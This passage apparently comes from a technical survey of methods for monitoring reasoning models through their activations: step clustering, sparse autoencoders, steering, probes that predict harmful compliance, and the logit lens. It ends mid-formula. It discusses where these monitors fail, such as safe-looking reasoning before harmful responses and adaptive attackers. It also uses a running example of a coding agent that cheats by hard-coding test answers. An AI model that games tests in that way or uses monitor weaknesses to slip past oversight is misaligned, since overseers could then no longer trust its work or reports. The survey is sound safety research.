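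The abstract gives an accuracy improvement of around 10%, while the text gives an average of 3.58%. The average over the nine comparisons is about 2.4 percentage points. The 10-point gain occurred only once, on a test of 30 problems, where it amounts to three more correct answers. The method saved tokens in all nine comparisons and lowered accuracy in only one. Some of the gains may come from the limit on output length, which was 16,384 tokens for AIME and 8,192 for the other tests. A model stuck in a loop can reach the limit without giving an answer, and stopping the loop earlier gives the model a chance to answer.

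Li and colleagues measured only accuracy and length, so their results don't show how often the detected loops were real. Repetition in z also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has returned to an earlier idea, because z records how far the model moves between steps, not where it is. A model that calculates and then checks each candidate in a list could produce a regular pattern of long and short moves even though every candidate is new. Comparing **h**_t directly with the vectors from earlier steps would help distinguish such a systematic search from a real loop.

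### Clusters that may record position

Steps can also be sorted into groups. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this for three small models that had been prompted to reason in numbered steps. Their method builds up a description of the trace as it goes along:

1. Put the last-layer activations of the tokens in step *t* into a matrix **X**_t with one row per token, after reducing each activation to 128 numbers.
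2. Calculate **X**_tᵀ**X**_t, a 128 × 128 matrix that records how the coordinates vary together (an uncentred covariance matrix), and add it to the total from the earlier steps: **G**_t = **G**_{t−1} + **X**_tᵀ**X**_t.
3. Represent the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of **G**_t. Each eigenvalue measures how far the token vectors extend along one of the matrix's main directions.
4. Sort the steps into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each step to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
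5. Count how often a step in cluster *i* leads to a step in cluster *j*, and divide by the number of transitions out of *i*.

The last step models the trace as a Markov chain, in which the next cluster depends only on the current one, and produces a table of transition probabilities between clusters.

The running total in **G**_t creates a problem. The sum of all its eigenvalues equals the total squared length of every token vector so far:

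λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₂₈ = Σ ‖**x**‖² over all tokens up to step *t*.

This sum can only grow as the model writes, and no single eigenvalue can fall, because the matrix added at each step has no negative eigenvalues. If every token vector has a squared length of 10 and every step has 30 tokens, the sum is 300 after one step, 600 after two and 900 after three, regardless of the steps' content. A clustering algorithm could therefore divide these vectors into early, middle and late steps without capturing anything about their meaning.

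Yu and colleagues looked at where each cluster tends to appear, but they treated the result as support for the labels they had given the clusters by hand. They did not test whether position alone could produce the same clusters. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, the Llama model's clusters appeared on average in this order: option analysis, problem framing, answer synthesis, scenario description, detailed option evaluation. It would be strange for a model to put its answer together before describing the scenario. This order also doesn't match the usual path the paper describes, which is scenario description, option evaluation and then answer synthesis. Both problems make more sense if the clusters mainly reflect each step's position in the reasoning.

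The researchers also simulated traces from the transition table and checked whether the clusters appeared in the same average order as in the real traces. The order matched in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. However, clusters that reflected only a step's position would also pass this check, since early steps lead to later ones. A better control would cluster the steps by the number of tokens written so far and measure how closely the two groupings match. Another would leave out the running total and divide each step's matrix by the number of tokens in that step.

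Eigenvalues also don't measure direction, so two traces on unrelated subjects can have the same eigenvalues if their token vectors are equally spread out. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *How Hard Does It Think?*, where they don't compare eigenvalues between layers because the main directions may differ from one layer to the next. They still use Yu and colleagues' method to sort steps into seven clusters.

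They then measure "reasoning energy", which is how much the similarities between a step's tokens change from one layer of the model to the next. This energy differs between clusters. With Phi-4-mini on school mathematics, for example, the last cluster had the lowest energy. If the clusters mostly reflect a step's position, this is a difference between early and late steps, and not necessarily between kinds of reasoning.

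Wei and colleagues also used energy and cluster statistics, together with the length of the trace, to predict which answers were wrong. Over 18 comparisons, the full method's F1 was on average less than 0.01 higher than that of length alone. High scores can also be misleading, because a monitor that flags every trace gets a high F1 when nearly all the answers are wrong. The highest score was 0.974, for Phi-4-mini on a dataset where it answered only 5% of the questions correctly, and flagging every trace would have scored the same.

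### Learning categories with a sparse autoencoder

K-means puts each step in a single group, while a sparse autoencoder allows several categories at once. It rewrites an activation **h** as a sum of learned directions,

**h** ≈ z₁**w**₁ + z₂**w**₂ + … + **b**,

where each **w** is the direction of one feature, each z is the strength of that feature, and **b** is a constant. Training minimises the difference between the two sides while keeping most of the strengths at zero, either by penalising them or by allowing only the *K* largest to remain. The second version is called a Top-K autoencoder. Nobody tells the network what the features should stand for, so someone has to interpret them afterwards.

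*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used a Top-K autoencoder to find categories of reasoning. Autoencoders often have many thousands of features, but this one had between 5 and 50, so it had to find broad differences between sentences. The researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in each sentence and assumed that each sentence mainly belonged to one to three categories. For each feature, a language model then read the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly, along with 100 random ones from the same cluster, and gave the category a title and a description.

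To choose the number of categories, the researchers tried ten sizes on six layers of each of nine reasoning models. They scored every combination by averaging three measures:

- **Consistency:** how well a language model could use the titles and descriptions to sort sentences into the right categories, measured by F1.
- **Completeness:** how confident a language model was when it assigned sentences to categories.
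- **Independence:** the share of category pairs that a language model rated as less than 0.5 similar in meaning.

The scores generally rose with the number of categories, but more slowly after about 10 to 20. For each model, the researchers looked for the point where the scores began to level off and chose between 5 and 15 categories. This is a reasonable compromise, but the scores don't show that models have a particular number of ways to reason. The completeness measure also depends on a language model's confidence, which could be high for a category that is easy to recognise by its wording.

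The categories were stable. When the researchers trained one 15-category autoencoder five times from different random starting points, on average 93.3% of the features had a close match between any two runs, compared with the roughly 30% they cite for large autoencoders. For one model, 14 of the 15 category labels also matched labels written by people. This comparison with human labels is a more direct check than ReasonType received, but it can't show whether a feature responds to the act of checking or to a phrase such as "Let me check", because a person and a language model would both label a cluster of sentences beginning with that phrase as checking.

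Categories this broad would be of limited use for finding misbehaviour, because the coding agent's plan to return stored answers and a plan to write a general parser could both fall under planning. A monitor could use the category to find the plans in a long trace but would still have to read them. Venhoff and colleagues also note that their categories are biased towards mathematics, so an agent's work might need a new set.

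### What steering adds

If a feature corresponds to a kind of reasoning, changing it should change how the model reasons. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. They built a hybrid of each reasoning model and its base model, the version before reasoning training.

Both models predict the next token. Where they agree, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the strongest category in the reasoning model's activation, and the program adds a vector for that category to the base model's activations. The base model then writes the token. The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

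recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 87.6%, its base model 63.9% and the hybrid 75.7%, so the hybrid recovered about half of the gap between the other two. Recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but was much lower for models trained to imitate another model's traces. The four trained only by imitation averaged 8.5%. The paper reports 11% for imitation-trained models, which is the average when QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included.

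Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for the imitation-trained models could also come from how they optimised the vectors.

In two pairs of models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. In control experiments, choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The categories therefore carry useful information about what the reasoning model will do next.

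The vectors may encode particular next words rather than meaning. The researchers trained each vector to make the base model produce the same next token as the reasoning model at points where their predictions differed. A vector that makes "Wait" more likely at the right moments could improve accuracy because the model then has to continue from "Wait". The researchers argue that steering only 5–12% of tokens can't dictate the answers. That is a good argument against the vectors memorising solutions, but a few well-placed words can still change the rest of a trace.

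Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, also used an autoencoder to look for kinds of reasoning, but gave it 2,048 features. They split traces from a small DeepSeek model at blank lines and used the activation at each blank line to represent a step. GPT-5 then labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers found the features most active for each label. The features for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact groups that partly overlapped.

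To steer the model, they averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector. At the end of each step, they strengthened or removed the part of the activation that pointed in that direction:

**h**′ = **h** + α **w**(**w** · **h**).

A positive α strengthens reflection and a negative α weakens it. The number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 problems changed as follows.

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
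|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The vector was found using mathematics problems, but it also worked on other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, strengthening the vector raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8, and weakening it lowered the number to 45.4.

These effects are clear, but the researchers edited the output of the last layer, at the token just before the next step begins. No later layer processes that vector, so the edit can directly affect only the choice of the next token, which is the first word of the next step. If the edit makes "Wait" less likely there, the model will reflect less often, even if the feature represents only a preference for that word.

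Another result from the same study fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues searched for features that make the model more certain about its next token and combined them into a confidence vector. Adding it reduced reflection on the AIME problems from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Steps began with "Wait" or "Alternatively" less often, and words and numbers used in calculation became more common. The researchers present confidence as a newly discovered behaviour, but they chose certainty as the target before searching, so the autoencoder did not find the category unaided.

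Changing a feature can also affect more than the intended behaviour. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the three most active features in a reasoning model and found that its mathematical formatting got worse as well. One of these features accounted for 82% to 100% of the strongest token activations, depending on problem difficulty, so it is unlikely to represent one particular kind of reasoning.

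### Evidence that features respond to words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse autoencoders may favour wording over reasoning because of how they work. A word such as "wait" looks much the same every time, while the reasoning around it varies. Ma and colleagues model an activation as

**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**,

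where **v**₁ is the fixed direction of the word and **g** is a random vector spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The autoencoder in this model already has the right directions and only has to choose how strongly to use each one. It minimises

‖**h** − **Wz**‖² + λ Σ|z_i|,

where the columns of **W** are the *k* directions and λ sets the penalty for using them. Because the directions are at right angles, the best solution is to move each coordinate of **h** towards zero by λ/2, and to set it to zero if it is smaller than that. This does little harm to one large coordinate, but it can wipe out many small ones. On average, the squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

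*b*² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*).

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The word's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75. If the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1, so most of them become zero. By the formula, at most 1.4% of their squared length survives. With 16 directions, the limit is 48%.

The calculation shows how an autoencoder could keep a word and lose the reasoning that goes with it, but not that this happens in practice. A real autoencoder learns its own directions, so if all cases of reflection shared something besides their wording, it could learn a direction for that and keep it as easily as the word. Ma and colleagues describe the model as motivation for their experiments.

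The researchers collected features that were much more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Then they took the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text. A feature that represents reasoning should not activate much on "wait" in a news story.

Across 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, including those with small effects. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Wording alone therefore explains much of the activity of many features, but the 45% to 90% range overstates how many depend on it strongly.

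The remaining features did not respond much to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to work out what activated them. For up to ten rounds, it wrote two kinds of test:

- Text without reasoning that should activate the feature. This counted as a success if the activation was more than half of the feature's highest value on the original reasoning samples.
- A paraphrase of a reasoning passage that should not activate it. This counted as a success if the activation was below 5% of that value.

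They tested 248 features this way, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is strong evidence against naming a feature after the texts that activate it most. The broader claim is less certain because it depends on whether Gemini's paraphrases preserved the reasoning, and on a strict definition of a reasoning feature. Under that definition, a feature has to respond to reasoning in general but not to words associated with it, and stay active when the wording changes. A feature that responds to both the word "wait" and the act of reconsidering would fail, though it might still be useful for monitoring. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such mixed features, or reasoning spread over many features.

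Their steering test adds little. They strengthened three features in one model, and in the paper's abstract they describe the changes in accuracy as minimal, but one feature lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Strengthening a feature a lot can damage a model's output for many reasons, so this drop doesn't show what the feature represents.

The results also don't transfer directly to Venhoff and colleagues' categories. Ma and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on single tokens, and the main ones had 16,384 or 65,536 features. Venhoff and colleagues averaged over whole sentences and used at most 15 categories in their final sets. In a 29-token sentence, "Wait" contributes only one of the 29 activations averaged. The activations of later tokens can also carry information about that word, though, so averaging reduces the problem but may not remove it.

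### A test for meaning

To find out whether a cluster reflects meaning, an experimenter has to vary the meaning and the wording separately. Suppose a cluster contains steps in which a model checks a sum. For each step, the experimenter could prepare versions like these:

| Version | Example | If the cluster tracks checking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Wait, let me check the total again." | In the cluster |
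| Same function, different words | "Adding the column from the bottom up also gives 47." | Stays in the cluster |
| Same words, different function | "The clerk asked us to wait while they check the total again." | Leaves the cluster |
| Original, moved to another point in the trace | "Wait, let me check the total again." | Stays in the cluster |

The result is the share of each version that the method puts in the cluster. If 85% of the reworded checks stay and only 10% of the sentences with the same words do, the cluster groups sentences by function, while the reverse result would show that it groups them by wording. If moving a sentence alone changes its cluster, the method is recording position. For clusters meant to capture content, the experimenter should also include contradictions such as "The parser will work on other dates" and "The parser will not work on other dates".

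The experimenter should fix the clusters before preparing the sentences and match the versions for length. People who don't know which cluster a sentence came from should confirm that each version has the intended meaning. It would also help to test how well two simple classifiers predict the clusters, one from word counts and the other from the number of tokens so far. If either does nearly as well as the vectors, there is little reason to think the clusters capture anything more than wording or position.

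A model's activations may also differ between sentences it wrote and sentences written by someone else, as the blackmail experiments suggest. Instead of supplying sentences, the experimenter could have the model continue from the same point many times and pick the continuations that fit each row of the table.

The test also needs a case that is known to pass. A language-model judge that has read the definition of checking should sort most of the sentences correctly. If it can't, the problem is probably in the sentences. Without such a case, a result like 0 out of 248 could mean either that the features miss the meaning or that the test is too strict.

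## Predicting behaviour from activations during reasoning

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether the model's final response will be harmful, from the model's activations. The researcher chooses the property first and trains the probe on examples with and without it, whereas clusters and autoencoder features have to be interpreted after a program finds them. A probe might detect a decision that the written reasoning leaves out, but it might also learn something that merely accompanied the property in the training examples.

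### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here **h** is the activation, **w** holds the weights and *b* is a constant. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 0.8 and the score about 0.69. Real activations have thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until examples with the property tend to score high and the others low. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler method. It subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and measures how closely a new activation points in the direction of the difference.

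Using a probe requires choosing a token and a layer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses the last token before the reasoning starts, to test whether the activations already predict the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses a layer from the middle of the model, and its simplest probe averages the score over all tokens. Probes can also be used on reasoning that isn't written out. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies linear probes to a model that passes on its intermediate results as vectors.

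Comparing the score with a threshold turns it into a verdict. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates, with the most weight on false alarms. Suppose a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. If a threshold of 0.5 gives 4% false alarms and 10% misses, the weighted sum is 10 × 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.50. If a threshold of 0.8 gives 1% false alarms and 25% misses, the sum is 0.35, so 0.8 is the better choice even though it produces more misses.

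Running a probe during generation adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and a linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers adds about 4,000. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes, which are somewhat more complex, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Collecting labelled examples costs more than running the probe.

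### Predicting whether a response will be safe

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether a probe could predict from a model's reasoning whether it would comply with a harmful request. They used five open-weight models from early 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned these models on reasoning problems without further safety training, which tends to weaken refusals. The reasoning traces often contain mixed signals about whether the model will comply. In one example, the model recognises in its reasoning that a request is illegal, then provides the instructions anyway.

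The researchers produced their labels by cutting traces short:

1. Give the model a harmful request and let it reason up to a token limit, such as 500.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. Cut the trace after each sentence in turn, and have the model write a final response from there.
4. Have the benchmark's automatic judge decide whether each response is safe.
5. Pair that verdict with the last-layer activation at the last token before the cut.

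For the model s1.1-7B, the 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark yielded 10,263 examples. Examples from the same request resemble one another, so there are far fewer than 10,263 independent cases. Chan and colleagues tested the probes on requests kept out of training, which prevents the worst effects of this similarity. They also reduced each activation to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

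The table gives F1 scores for s1.1-7B. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on the text of the traces, and prompted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

| | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the rate of safe responses | 0.270 | 0.244 | 0.331 |
| ModernBERT | 0.436 | 0.319 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| Linear probe | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.737 |

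These scores treat safe responses as the class to find. This makes sense even for a safety monitor, because scoring harmful responses would make a useless classifier look good. About 73% of the StrongReject responses were harmful, so a classifier that called everything harmful would reach an F1 of 0.84 on the harmful class. If the probe's precision and recall for safe responses were both 0.69, its F1 would be 0.69 on the safe class and 0.89 on the harmful class.

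According to the abstract, the probe significantly outperforms all text-based methods. This is true for F1, which depends on the threshold, but the results are more mixed for the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance at all thresholds. The text methods in the next table include the benchmark's own harmfulness classifier, applied either to the whole trace or to each paragraph separately.

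| Model (StrongReject) | F1: probe | F1: best text method | Area: probe | Area: best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 0.691 | 0.521 | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| s1.1-14B | 0.548 | 0.468 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.751 | 0.666 | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.563 | 0.440 | 0.527 | 0.532 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.580 | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.611 |

On both R1-Distill models, a text classifier matched or beat the probe by this measure, and on s1.1-14B the two were level. Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a better-placed threshold. (The paper's ModernBERT results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are also identical to those for s1.1-7B, down to the error margins, which looks like a copying mistake. They are too low to affect the table above.)

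Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with people. Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 test examples, and some of them first received 100 labelled training examples. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had the highest F1, ahead of the students and of GPT-4.1 with the examples in its prompt. Students who had the training examples did slightly worse than those who didn't, with an average F1 of 0.52 against 0.57. They also agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.29 against 0.50.

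In interviews, the students said they relied on cues such as the length of the trace or the word "illegal", and the researchers suspect that the training examples encouraged this. With seven people, the difference in F1 could easily be due to chance. At least one student in the trained group didn't refer back to the examples, and another estimated that studying them properly would take 12 hours.

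The researchers attribute the text monitors' failure to unfaithful reasoning. That may explain it, but the probe also had an advantage over GPT-4.1-nano because it had learned from the monitored model's own behaviour. A reader who doesn't know that a particular model often calls a request illegal and then complies will misjudge its traces even if they are faithful.

The probe could also predict responses before the reasoning ended, which is useful because once the response exists, the judge that supplied the labels can read it. With s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end. Probes trained to predict the response at the point where the trace was cut also worked for responses many sentences later, and did better than probes trained to predict those later responses. Chan and colleagues take this to suggest that whether the model complies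 is largely settled early. Another possible reason the specialised probes did worse is that they had fewer training examples, since each trace provides only one for a given starting point and distance.

### Following the score through the trace

A probe that uses one token can give a different result at the next token. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the scores from such probes changed by 0.26 on average between consecutive tokens. They therefore combine all the tokens so far and track how the resulting score changes.

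Their probe passes each activation through a small neural network φ, and keeps the highest value that each output coordinate has reached:

**u**_t = max over *i* ≤ *t* of φ(**h**_i), s_t = **w** · **u**_t + *b*.

It does this at 12 to 14 layers and combines their scores. The coordinates of **u** can never fall, but the score can, because some weights are negative. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, three tokens that produce (0.2, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 1.2) give running maximums of (0.2, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 1.2), and scores of 0.3, 1.1 and 0.2.

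The probe was trained mostly on existing labelled conversations put into a template about harmful content, so no reasoning had to be generated. It was then tested on predicting whether a model's final response would be harmful, as judged by the classifier WildGuard. The table shows AUC averaged over seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | Last token only | Average over tokens | Running maximum |
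|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| The models' own traces | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

Combining tokens clearly helps, but using only the last token does much less harm when the probe is trained on the models' own traces. This may be why Chan and colleagues' probe, which was trained on such traces, worked with a single token. In an earlier version of the paper, averaging appeared to do little better than chance because low-precision arithmetic had rounded away the small differences that determined the verdict.

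The sequence of scores is the probe's trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe it with 55 features in six groups and give these to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Group | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Overall level | Mean, maximum, variance and final score |
| Shape and trend | Slope, largest fall from a peak, amount recovered after that fall |
| Phases | Mean score in each third of the reasoning |
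| Start of reasoning | Jump between the end of the prompt and the first reasoning token |
| Sustained signals | Longest run above 0.7 or 0.9, how often the score crosses its own mean |
| Landmarks | Position of the peak, ratio of the reasoning's mean score to the prompt's |

Suppose one trace scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The final reading is the same for both, but the slopes are −0.1 and +0.1 per reading.

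The researchers compared the random forest with the final pooled score from the same probe to see what the trajectory adds. For each of the seven models, they trained a probe on each of four collections of harmful and harmless conversations and tested it on all four, which gave 112 comparisons.

| AUC of the final score alone | Comparisons | Average gain from the trajectory | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
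|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | +0.217 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | +0.068 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory improves prediction a great deal when the probe is weak, but gives no improvement on average when the probe is good. The comparison also favours the trajectory, because the random forest was trained on labels of the models' actual behaviour, while the underlying probe was trained only on the template data. When the test data matched the training data, the random forest's AUC averaged 0.964 over the seven models, compared with 0.960 for a single pooled score from a probe trained on the models' own traces. Training the probe on better data would therefore have given nearly the same improvement in that setting.

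An activation monitor would be most useful where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. The study included 508 such cases. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe responses, the final score alone caught 38.4% of the 508 cases and the trajectory caught 42.1%, which was not a significant difference. Each method missed more than half, though some of the labels may be debatable. In one case, the model repeatedly reasoned that the prank calls should be harmless, but WildGuard labelled the response harmful because it suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker.

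The running maximum, like the running total in Yu and colleagues' clusters, may partly reflect how long the model has been writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting its probe to a window of recent sentences. The probe predicts whether the model has no answer yet, an intermediate guess or its final answer.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), to predict which of four answers the model would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the answer being present in only a few tokens, which can be anywhere in a long trace.

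An attention probe solves this by learning which tokens to use:

score = Σ a_i (**v** · **h**_i), with a_i = e^(**q** · **h**_i) / Σ e^(**q** · **h**_j).

The learned vector **q** determines how much each token counts, and **v** determines what the token contributes to the score. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, this probe could predict the final answer long before a language model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, both methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

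The probes had been trained only on MMLU questions. Additional training on 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference, and for DeepSeek-R1 the probe's confidence matched its accuracy on both sets. This is good evidence that probes can work on very large models. It is a fairly easy test of transfer, though, because both sets use multiple-choice questions with options A to D.

Probes transferred less reliably between collections of harmful requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on Aegis. For Gemma-4-12B, the AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.307, well below 0.5, which means the probe usually scored harmful responses lower than safe ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.693, but knowing to reverse them would have required labelled examples from Aegis. The trajectory classifier raised the AUC to 0.802 without any Aegis data, and to 0.933 after it was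 retrained on Aegis trajectories with the probe unchanged.

In mathematics, trajectory classifiers were trained to predict wrong answers on one of two datasets and tested on the other. For five of the seven models, the classifiers did no better than the final score alone, and on GSM8K they did substantially worse. The main exceptions were the two Gemma models, which had the weakest probes on GSM8K. Using the trajectory improved their predictions a lot on that dataset.

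Probes can also fail on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One possible cause is averaging scores over tokens. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens score +5 each and all others score −1. The average is +0.2 with 80 other tokens, but −0.94 with 1,980. A probe that uses the highest score instead still gets +5, but a long harmless prompt has more chances for one token to score high by accident.

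The new probe designs, which use the maximum over tokens or over short windows, handled long prompts better. None of the study's methods greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google has deployed probes informed by this work, but the study covered only user prompts and left probes on a model's output to future research.

*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on a narrower task. Its probe detects when a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information changed, and on five when two of these changed at once. The type of error stayed the same in these tests, whereas moving from WildGuardMix to Aegis may also change what counts as harmful.

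*$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), which is about diffusion language models, points out that a developer fits a probe once, while the model and its safety policy may change later. A new version may represent the same behaviour in a different direction, so an operator would need to retest the probe after every update, on labelled traces from the new version.

### Meaning or something that goes with it

A probe's high AUC shows that activations contain information about an outcome. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. A high AUC also doesn't show that the probe has found the property it was designed to detect. For example, the same paper trains probes to tell from activations at the end of a reasoning step whether the step adds, subtracts or multiplies. A probe could do this by recognising a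 trace of the word "plus".

Chan and colleagues' probe already performed well above chance before the model had written any reasoning, when it could only use the request. Some requests are more likely to be refused than others, so a probe can learn which topics lead to refusals without detecting a decision. The F1 of their probe rose during the reasoning, which suggests that it learns more than topics.

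In mathematics, too, predictions of wrong answers were about as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues interpret this as instability that appears almost immediately. The probe could also be detecting difficult problems, since many of the eventual mistakes can't have happened by that point.

Another possibility, given the layer Chan and colleagues chose, is that their probe detects the model's next word, which may also explain the effect of Zhang and colleagues' last-layer edits. If a model tends to begin its refusals with certain words, the probe could be detecting those words just before they appear. Comparing it with a probe on a middle layer would help to test this.

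A probe for the coding agent could go wrong in the same way. If agents in the training data stored the test's answers mainly on hard tasks with few tests, a probe could get a high AUC by recognising such tasks. It could then flag honest agents on hard tasks and miss cheating on easy ones. To rule this out, an experimenter could run the agent 100 times on one task and check whether the probe separates the runs where it cheats from those where it doesn't. The task is the same in every run, so its difficulty can't help the probe.

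Another test is to change the activation along the direction the probe has learned and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Chan and colleagues suggest future work of this kind and acknowledge that their result may be only a correlation. Such a test would have the same weakness as the steering experiments with autoencoders.

### What a reviewer can do with a score

If the probe gives the coding agent's trace a score of 0.93, the reviewer can't tell from the score which step caused the flag, or whether the problem is the plan, the edit or the final claim, because the score is a sum over thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning. An attention probe can show which tokens contributed most to the score, which narrows the search but doesn't explain why those tokens matter. Language-model monitors at least output a reason that the reviewer can check against the trace, although it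 is sometimes a rationalisation.

Kramár and colleagues' system uses a probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

This arrangement works less well for reasoning that looks safe but precedes a harmful action. If the score falls in the middle range, the language model may clear the trace because the text looks harmless. A human reviewer would have the same difficulty with an innocent-looking trace that scored high, and after many false alarms might start to dismiss such flags. The reviewer could have the agent continue several times from the flagged point in an isolated copy of its environment, much as Chan and colleagues did to obtain their labels, and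 inspect what it does instead of rereading the text.

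## Translating hidden states into words

A probe gives a score for a property that someone chose in advance. Other methods turn an activation into words, which could show a reviewer something nobody thought to look for. For example, if the coding agent has settled on storing the three answers, a readout might include "fixed" or "fake" even where the written plan sounds harmless. The simplest method is a single matrix multiplication that produces a list of words. The most elaborate methods use a second language model to write whole sentences, but that model can make things up.

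### The logit lens

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its last-layer activation by an output matrix **W**_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, does the same with an activation from an earlier layer:

lens(**h**) = softmax(**W**_U norm(**h**)).

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the rows for "test", "parser" and "wait" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Without rescaling, the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

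The method needs no training, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the model, because each layer adds its result to the activation instead of replacing it. It is less true in earlier layers, where the lists can become unreadable.

### Correcting for the remaining layers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a correction they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change in an activation would change the last-layer activations at the same token and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities, and they average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

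**J**_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t over all *t*, *t*′ ≥ *t* and prompts,

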